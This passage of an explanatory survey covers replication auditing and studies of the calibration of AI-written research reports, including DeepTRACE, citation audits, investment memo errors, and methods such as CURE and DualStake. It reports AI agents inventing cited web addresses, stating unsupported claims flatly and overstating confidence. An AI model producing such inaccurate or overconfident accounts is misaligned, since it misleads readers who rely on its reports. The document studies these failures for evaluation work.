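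The definition of success matters more than the unit. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest figure comes from requiring the original effect to lie within the replication's margin of error. The highest comes from pooling the old and new data, which favours success because the original result was positive. A forecaster who gave every paper a 50% chance would be almost perfectly calibrated by the usual definition, overconfident by 21 points by the strictest, and underconfident by 25 points by the most generous. An auditor should therefore define what makes a claim true before checking any.

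#### Was the replicated sample random?

The organisers drew the 3,900 papers at random within strata, and chose the first 600 papers eligible for replication in a similar way. But after they expanded the list to 1,500, a paper got a replication only if a team with the right expertise and resources took it on. Teams completed replications for 164 of the 1,500 papers, or 11%. Psychology made up 25% of the eligible papers but 35% of those with completed replications.

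Without assumptions about the other 1,336 papers, the results show only that between 5% and 94% of the eligible papers would replicate. Weighting each discipline by its share of the eligible papers changes the estimate from 49.3% to 49.9%, so the surplus of psychology papers had little effect on it. But reweighting can't correct for selection within a discipline. Cheap studies were easier to repeat, and Tyner and colleagues say that expensive ones could plausibly be more, less or equally replicable.

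#### Does failure to replicate mean that a claim is false?

A true claim can fail to replicate because the new study misses a real effect by chance, contains a mistake, or differs from the original in a way that matters. Two studies that share a flaw, such as a faulty measure, can also agree on a false claim. The SCORE teams used large samples to reduce the risk of missing a real effect by chance. The typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. But the median effect in the replications was 0.10 on a correlation scale, compared with 0.25 in the original studies, and smaller effects are easier to miss.

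Replication therefore resembles a checker that makes errors, and correcting for those errors gives a rough idea of how much they matter. If there is no real effect, a replication will find a significant one in the original direction about 2.5% of the time. If replications detect 95% of real effects, a success rate of 55.1% implies that 57% of the claims are true. If they detect 80%, it implies 68%. The 2.5% doesn't allow for flaws that a replication shares with the original study, and accounting for them would lower both estimates.

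Tyner and colleagues conclude, "The problem to solve is not unreplicability per se, it is overconfidence." Their data support the point about uncertainty, but the replications alone don't measure how confident the original authors were.

Other SCORE teams re-examined the original data. According to the Center for Open Science, data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Researchers were able to repeat the original analysis for 143 papers, and 74% of these gave at least approximately the same result. For each of 100 papers, at least five analysts chose their own methods, and 74% of their analyses led to the original conclusion. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, by Abatayo and colleagues, found that results on these tests were only weakly related to replication. Passing one kind of check is therefore weak evidence that a paper would pass another.

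### How well people and machines predicted replication

Two groups of people scored 3,000 of the papers. Participants in Replication Markets answered surveys and traded bets on the outcomes, while those in repliCATS discussed each claim in small groups before giving probabilities. Most of the papers would never have an outcome to score these forecasts against, a problem surrogate scoring is meant to solve.

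*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability* (Mody and colleagues) compares forecasts from Replication Markets and repliCATS with the results of 37 replications. Given a random pair of papers, one that replicated and one that didn't, each method scored the one that replicated higher about 76% of the time. Replication Markets classified 73% of the papers correctly and repliCATS 68%. The Center for Open Science's announcement gives 76% and 78%, the figures for each group's best-performing metric. With 37 outcomes, the standard error is seven or eight percentage points, so these results can't show which method is more accurate.

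A smaller study had similar results. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes, with an uncertainty range of 0.07 to 0.69. They conclude that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting one.

*Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*, by Rajtmajer and colleagues, describes three systems built to predict the experts' scores. The systems did worse than the experts. Their scores were distributed somewhat like the experts' scores, but they failed to separate the claims that replicated from those that did not. An AI author trained to imitate the confidence of expert writing could similarly use "probably" and "certainly" in plausible proportions but attach them to the wrong claims.

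### The replicability prediction challenge

In 2025 the Center for Open Science invited the public to predict whether research claims would replicate. Teams received past replication results as training data, then built automated systems to give each new claim a probability of replicating. The organisers compared each team's Brier score with 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

| Round | Teams | Claims scored | Share that replicated | Teams that beat 0.25 | Gap in replication rate between top and bottom fifths |
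|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 52% | 0 | 4 points |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 55% | 15 | about 45 points |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 46% | 8 | 32 points |

The last column compares the claims that the systems rated most and least likely to replicate. In round 1, about half the claims in each group replicated, so the ratings gave almost no information about which claims would replicate.

After the teams received the outcomes of round 1, calibration and resolution both improved in round 2, and *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that the typical system's share of correct classifications rose from 51% to 63%. The Center for Open Science wants Brier scores consistently below 0.20 before it considers automated prediction a viable way to evaluate research. The published comparisons use each team's best-scoring set of predictions, which makes the teams look better than if they had to pick one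 set in advance.

In round 3, performance fell again, especially among the most confident predictions. The systems may have overestimated the replication rate by about ten points because they had learned from rounds in which more claims replicated. This would not explain the worst results, since raising otherwise calibrated forecasts by ten points adds only 0.01 to the Brier score. Round 3 also had only 41 claims, which came from a different project, on health behaviour.

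### Epistemic spot checks of books

Some readers check a few of a non-fiction book's claims before deciding how far to trust the rest. The blogger Elizabeth Van Nostrand has published a series of these checks, called "epistemic spot checks". A reader might choose claims that the book's argument depends on, that seem surprising or that are easy to look up, often from the early chapters to decide whether to keep reading. These are sensible choices, but none of them gives a random sample.

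Even when the claims are chosen at random, checking only a handful can reveal only large differences in reliability. Suppose that 5% of the claims in a sound book are false, and 40% of those in a poor one. Finding five true claims in five checks is ten times as likely with the sound book, while finding two false ones is 16 times as likely with the poor book. If the poor book's error rate is 15% instead, five true claims are less than twice as likely with the sound book. Five checks would therefore usually miss the overconfidence in the invented report's plain assertions, where 15% were false instead of 5%.

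Because there are so few checks, the reader has time to read the cited study, compare its methods with the claim and look for later research. This can reveal what kind of mistake the author makes. A wrong date is probably a slip, but an author who presents a correlation as a proven cause may be doing so throughout the book, so one such mistake is a good reason to check other claims for it.

Five checks are too few to measure calibration at several confidence levels, but the reader can still judge whether the evidence for each claim justifies how firmly the book states it. If two claims stated as settled fact each rest on one small study, the reader has reason to be cautious about the author's other unhedged claims, even if both claims are true.

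## What audits have found about the confidence of AI-written reports

Most audits of AI-written reports measure whether sources support the text. Studies that compare confidence with truth, claim by claim, mostly use biographies, exam questions or artificial tasks instead of reports. There is therefore very little direct evidence on the calibration of deep research agents' reports.

### What DeepTRACE counts as overconfidence

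*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) published a rate of overconfidence for public AI search and deep research tools. The audit used 303 questions, of which 168 were debate questions that assume a point of view, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An answer counts as one-sided unless it contains at least one statement for that view and one against it. A language model rated how confident each answer sounded, from 1 to 5, and its ratings correlated at 0.72 with those of human annotators. *DeepTRACE* classes an answer as overconfident if it is one-sided and has a rating of 5.

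| System | One-sided | Overconfident | Relevant statements with no supporting source | Citations that support their statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
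| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 58.9% | 31.4% |

The researchers rated fewer than 20% of each deep research agent's answers as overconfident, meaning confident and one-sided. This does not measure calibration, because they did not check whether the answers were true. A confident, one-sided answer may be right, since the evidence in some debates mostly supports one side, and a balanced answer can't count as overconfident even if it states dozens of falsehoods without hedging. Each answer also received only one rating, although GPT-5's deep research answers contained 142 statements on average.

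The score depends heavily on tone. Nearly all of Copilot's answers to debate questions were one-sided, but it scored zero because none of those answers had a confidence rating of 5. Perplexity's rate was also low, although the sources it listed supported almost none of its relevant statements. Even a rating of 4 could be far too confident for statements with so little support.

There are also reasons for some caution about the figures on sources. The AI judge's verdicts on whether sources supported claims had a correlation of only 0.62 with human verdicts. GPT-5's deep research mode scored exactly 87.5% on three measures and 12.5% on a fourth, which is an odd coincidence. The paper gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3% in the text but 50.3% in the table. The results date from August 2025, and developers have since replaced the models.

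### Newer audits of sources and citations

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the steps that six agents took on 100 questions and compared the agents' claims with the documents they had retrieved. Between 9.8% and 15.1% of the claims had no support in those documents. Another 7.5% to 21.4% were supported by a retrieved document, but not the one cited. These rates cover the agents' intermediate notes as well as their finished reports. They are probably higher than the rates for ordinary questions, because the researchers chose most of the questions because two other agents had done poorly on them, and made the rest impossible to answer.

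The two audits' results for Perplexity differ sharply. Its deep research agent had the largest share of unsupported statements in DeepTRACE, at 97.5%, and the smallest in the newer study, at 9.8%. The product may have improved, but the audits also used different questions and checked the claims against different evidence. DeepTRACE used only the sources listed with the answer, and left out the roughly 15% of web addresses that its software could not read. A rate of unsupported claims therefore means little unless the auditor says which documents the claims were checked against.

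Many of these errors are lost citations rather than invented claims. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined open-source systems in which several AI agents pass notes to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that assembles the final report introduced 84.7% of the report's errors. About 31% of that agent's errors were statements that its notes did not fully support, and the rest were citation mistakes. The automated judge behind these figures agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 test sentences.

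Most of these errors are missing citations, which don't make a claim false and so have no direct bearing on calibration. The unsupported statements are more relevant, since turning another agent's "probably" into a flat assertion would produce one. Hirsch and colleagues don't count such cases separately. They did find that the share of claims with adequate citations rose by five percentage points when they told the final agent not to use uncited notes and gave it excerpts from the original sources instead of summaries.

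An average can also obscure differences between products. Rao and colleagues found that 10.7% of the web addresses cited by two deep research agents were probably invented, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary web search. But Google's agent cited 113 addresses per question and invented about 15 of them, while OpenAI's cited 41 and invented one or two. OpenAI's rate, 3.5%, was lower than the average for ordinary search.

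### Errors in 1,440 investment memos

Knowing how often the evidence contradicts a claim is more useful for a confidence audit. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, using memos about 30 companies over 12 quarters. Four AI agents each wrote 360 memos from official documents such as company filings and earnings releases. An automated checker compared 77,272 claims with the same documents. It labelled a claim "refuted" only if the documents directly contradicted it.

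The last column below shows how many memos would contain a refuted claim if each agent's errors were independent and all its memos had the average number of claims. This column is not from the study.

| Agent | Claims per memo | Claims refuted | Memos with a refuted claim | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 63.2 | 1.77% | 36.9% | 68% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 49.8 | 1.28% | 40.6% | 47% |
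| DeepSeek (V4-Pro) | 48.4 | 1.17% | 40.3% | 43% |
| Qwen (3.8-flash) | 53.3 | 1.19% | 41.1% | 47% |

Codex had the highest error rate per claim but the fewest memos with an error, because its errors were clustered. Codex memos with any refuted claims had three on average, compared with about one and a half for the other agents. A third of Codex's refuted claims were statements that a company had not disclosed a figure when it had. In one memo, Home Depot's comparable sales growth was described as undisclosed in three sections, although the earnings release lists it as 0.8%.

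Luo and colleagues conclude that the memos need validation, since a reader can't tell which claim is wrong. That is sensible advice, but a 40% chance of at least one error isn't evidence of overconfidence. If a memo makes 50 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that at least one is false is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

so even a perfectly calibrated author who was 99% sure of every claim would produce about as many memos with errors.

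Suppose instead that a reader takes each plain statement as 95% likely, and so expects about 5% to be false. The auditor can test this after setting aside the claims that the checker considered outside factual verification. The checker refuted 2.2% of Codex's remaining claims and could not settle another 6.4%, so between 2.2% and 8.6% may be false. For Claude Code, the range is 1.4% to 12.9%. Both ranges include 5%, but they treat partly verified claims as true, which make up a third of Codex's claims and nearly half of Claude Code's. If the unconfirmed details in those claims were often wrong, the memos would be clearly overconfident.

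People who reviewed 200 of the claims labelled "refuted" agreed with the label on 188. The paper leaves blank the results of its audit of claims labelled "verified", so an auditor can't correct for errors that the checker missed. The checker is also unlikely to label some kinds of error "refuted". For example, if a memo describes an event after the reporting period, the documents may contain nothing to contradict it. These agents were also given the relevant documents, whereas a deep research agent has to find its own, which gives it more ways to go wrong.

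### When AI agents do their own research

An AI agent can also run experiments and write up the results. An auditor then needs the experiment's logs and data, because there may be no outside source to check the write-up against. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes agents that spent six days on each of two unpublished research questions. They completed all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both resulting papers. One recurring fault was poor judgement about what makes research publishable. An agent that can't judge the quality of its own work may also struggle to say how far readers should trust it, though the study did not test this.

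### Where a confidence figure can come from

Claims in real reports are hard to check. When Huang and colleagues gave specialists claims with known answers, those working alone were right about only 60.8% of them. Three controlled studies therefore use material that is easier to check.

The studies compare three measures of a model's confidence. The first is a probability or rating that the model writes in words or numbers. The second is the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) as it wrote. The third is how often the model's answers agree when it answers the same question several times.

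Suppose a report says the Port Arden tram line has 22 stops, and the author writes about the line ten more times. Six of the new texts give 22 stops, one gives 19 and three don't mention the number. Agreement is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Leaving out the three texts without a number would make it 6 out of 7, or 86%.

### Seven models' claims about people and other topics

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested all three sources on long answers by seven open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google Search, and a claim counted as true if GPT-4o judged it true.

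On biographies, confidence scores based on agreement between texts had a calibration error of 10 to 14 percentage points, while the models' own ratings of each claim from 0 to 10 had an error of 11 to 45 points. But on two broader sets of topics, the ratings had the smaller error for six of the seven models. Larger models generally gave better ratings, while agreement worked about equally well for small and large models.

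A small calibration error didn't always mean that the ratings were more useful. On one of the broader sets, Qwen2 7B's ratings had an error of 3.5 points, compared with 6.3 for agreement. But when one true and one false claim are picked at random, the true claim scores higher only 63% of the time with ratings, compared with 82% with agreement. I will call this percentage the ranking score. Guessing would give 50%. Agreement also had a better Brier score, at 0.099 against 0.117.

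Agreement among a model's texts was a much worse measure of confidence when texts that didn't mention a fact were left out. For Llama 3 8B on biographies, excluding them raised the calibration error from 10 to 37 points. Omitting a fact from some texts is apparently a sign of the model's doubt. Combining agreement with the model's ratings worked better than either alone and cut the error to about four points.

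Zhang and colleagues also compared the average confidence of all the claims in an answer with the share that were true. Models looked better calibrated by this measure than they did claim by claim, presumably because overconfidence in some claims offset underconfidence in others. A single confidence score for a whole report could hide such errors in the same way.

### 685,000 answers to science and arithmetic questions

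In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested up to 20 open-weight models on multiple-choice and arithmetic questions, many of them scientific. The models wrote out their reasoning, but the confidence applied to the final answer, not to each statement in the reasoning.

Stated probabilities clustered around a few high values. Among models trained to follow instructions, these probabilities showed no relationship with accuracy. OpenAI's gpt-oss models did slightly better on hard questions.

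Token probabilities had a different problem. In most model families, instruction training pushed nearly all the probability onto one answer, whether or not it was right. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which considered several options while reasoning, largely avoided this. Another method multiplies a confidence figure for every token, so long answers get a score close to zero. An answer of 1,000 tokens at 99% each would score

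0.99^1000 ≈ 0.004%

even if it were correct.

Only agreement between the final answers of ten attempts was well calibrated. Müller and colleagues warn that this measure would fail if a model kept making the same mistake, though they found no sign that this was common on their questions. It could be common in research reports. If the model finds the same outdated construction plan every time it writes about the Port Arden tram, all ten texts will give 22 stops, and agreement will be 100% on a false claim. Agreement is also harder to judge between two passages of open-ended prose than between two numbers.

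### SALT

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) avoids fallible judges by using tasks with only one right answer, so software can grade every item in a long answer exactly. In its benchmark, SALT, models multiply matrices, predict a program's output or translate a DNA sequence by a fixed rule. The study tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

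Token probabilities were better than stated confidence on both calibration and ranking. But within a single answer, many models had ranking scores of only 45% to 70%, so their confidence was often little better than guessing for identifying which items were wrong. Scores for whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, were more informative. Confidence that separates easy tasks from hard ones may therefore do little to help a reader find the false claim in one report.

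Reasoning before answering made models more accurate and better calibrated but worse at ranking. Amit and colleagues attribute the better calibration to the higher accuracy and found no significant further effect from reasoning itself.

Earlier errors also made later ones more likely. When 15% of the earlier items in an answer were wrong, the next item was right only about half the time. To test causation, the researchers changed correct items to wrong ones in the DNA task and had the model continue, and its later accuracy fell. If reports behave similarly, one false figure could lead to several false comparisons, which would reduce an audit's effective sample size.

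### Where the controlled studies disagree

Müller and colleagues found stated confidence almost useless, while Zhang and colleagues found that it worked fairly well on some topics. The results may differ because Zhang's models rated one short claim at a time, whereas Müller's judged a whole chain of reasoning. An auditor who asks an AI author for probabilities should probably ask about each claim separately.

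The results on token probabilities are easier to reconcile. In SALT, they did better than stated confidence, but stated confidence is easy to beat. Amit and colleagues also rescaled the token scores before measuring calibration. The rescaling method that worked best uses known answers, so an auditor could apply it only after checking a sample of claims. SALT's main comparison doesn't include agreement between repeated answers, so it doesn't show whether agreement would have identified the incorrect items.

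None of the three studies tested reports by current deep research agents. Zhang's models date from 2024, Müller's are open-weight models much smaller than the leading ones, and developers have since replaced the strongest models tested in SALT. The numbers are therefore a poor guide to today's systems, but the tests would be worth repeating on those systems.

### Training a model to state its confidence in each claim

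In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a model to list its claims, with a probability for each, before writing the answer. Their method, CURE, can then leave out claims whose probability falls below a chosen level and print the probabilities beside the rest. As with LoVeC, an auditor would not have to convert words into numbers.

Training for accuracy and calibration together failed. As the model became more accurate, it stated high confidence in nearly everything, with about 95% of its probabilities above 0.9. Liu and Wang therefore trained calibration first, using pairs of answers that made the same claims with different confidence. They then trained accuracy without applying the reward to the confidence figures.

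With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of biographical claims judged true rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but calibration error on biographies worsened from 0.124 to 0.189. On FactBench, a set of varied questions, calibration error fell from 0.162 to 0.136 and the ranking score rose from 54% to 67%. But the Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.195 on FactBench, and giving every claim the average accuracy of 84.4% would have scored 0.132. On biographies, the corresponding scores were 0.268 and 0.225. The probabilities can help rank claims, but a reader who took them at face value would do worse than one who used the average accuracy for every claim.

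CURE's training and testing both used truth labels from VeriScore. VeriScore was right about only 52.5% of claims in the DeepFact test, although those claims came from more specialised reports. CURE may therefore have learned partly to predict which claims VeriScore would label true.

### DualStake

Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DualStake*, trained small search agents that give short answers, not reports. The agents state their confidence twice, after the last search and again after answering. Before training, the first statement was better calibrated than the second. This suggests asking an AI author how strong its evidence is before it writes a claim.

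The reward for a right answer is the stated confidence, and the penalty for a wrong answer is the same amount. Confidence below 10% counts as 10%, and confidence above 90% counts as 90%. This is not a proper scoring rule. If an answer is 60% likely to be right, stating a confidence of c earns an average of

0.6c − 0.4c = 0.2c

so the agent does best by stating 90% or more. If the answer is only 40% likely to be right, the agent does best by stating 10% or less.

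Despite this flaw, the method reduced Qwen2.5 7B's average calibration error across eight sets of questions from 0.518 to 0.178 and raised its ranking score from 55% to 71%. Accuracy stayed at about 37%. The Brier score fell from 0.497 to 0.220, lower than the 0.258 from a rival method that uses the Brier score in its reward. But using each set's average accuracy as the stated confidence for every question in it would have given a Brier score of about 0.21, slightly better than the method's.

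A simple rescaling of the original agent's confidence had an even lower calibration error, 0.151. But its ranking score was only 54%, so the rescaled figures were almost no help in deciding which answers to doubt.

### Progressive confidence

The deep research agent built by Yuan and colleagues updates its confidence as it searches and reads. On a set of research questions with known answers, its calibration error was still large at 0.34, only slightly lower than the 0.36 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.39 for GPT-4o.

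Yuan and colleagues graded the agent's full reports for qualities such as readability and depth, not for accuracy. They note that the agent was more confident about figures and scientific facts than about philosophy or policy. That pattern is sensible, but it doesn't show that the confidence levels were right.

One of their examples gives reason for doubt. When the agent was researching the investor Duan Yongping, its search results included a sentence listing three investment principles, and its confidence was 3. It then opened a page that contained only that sentence, and its confidence rose to 8, although it had learned nothing new.
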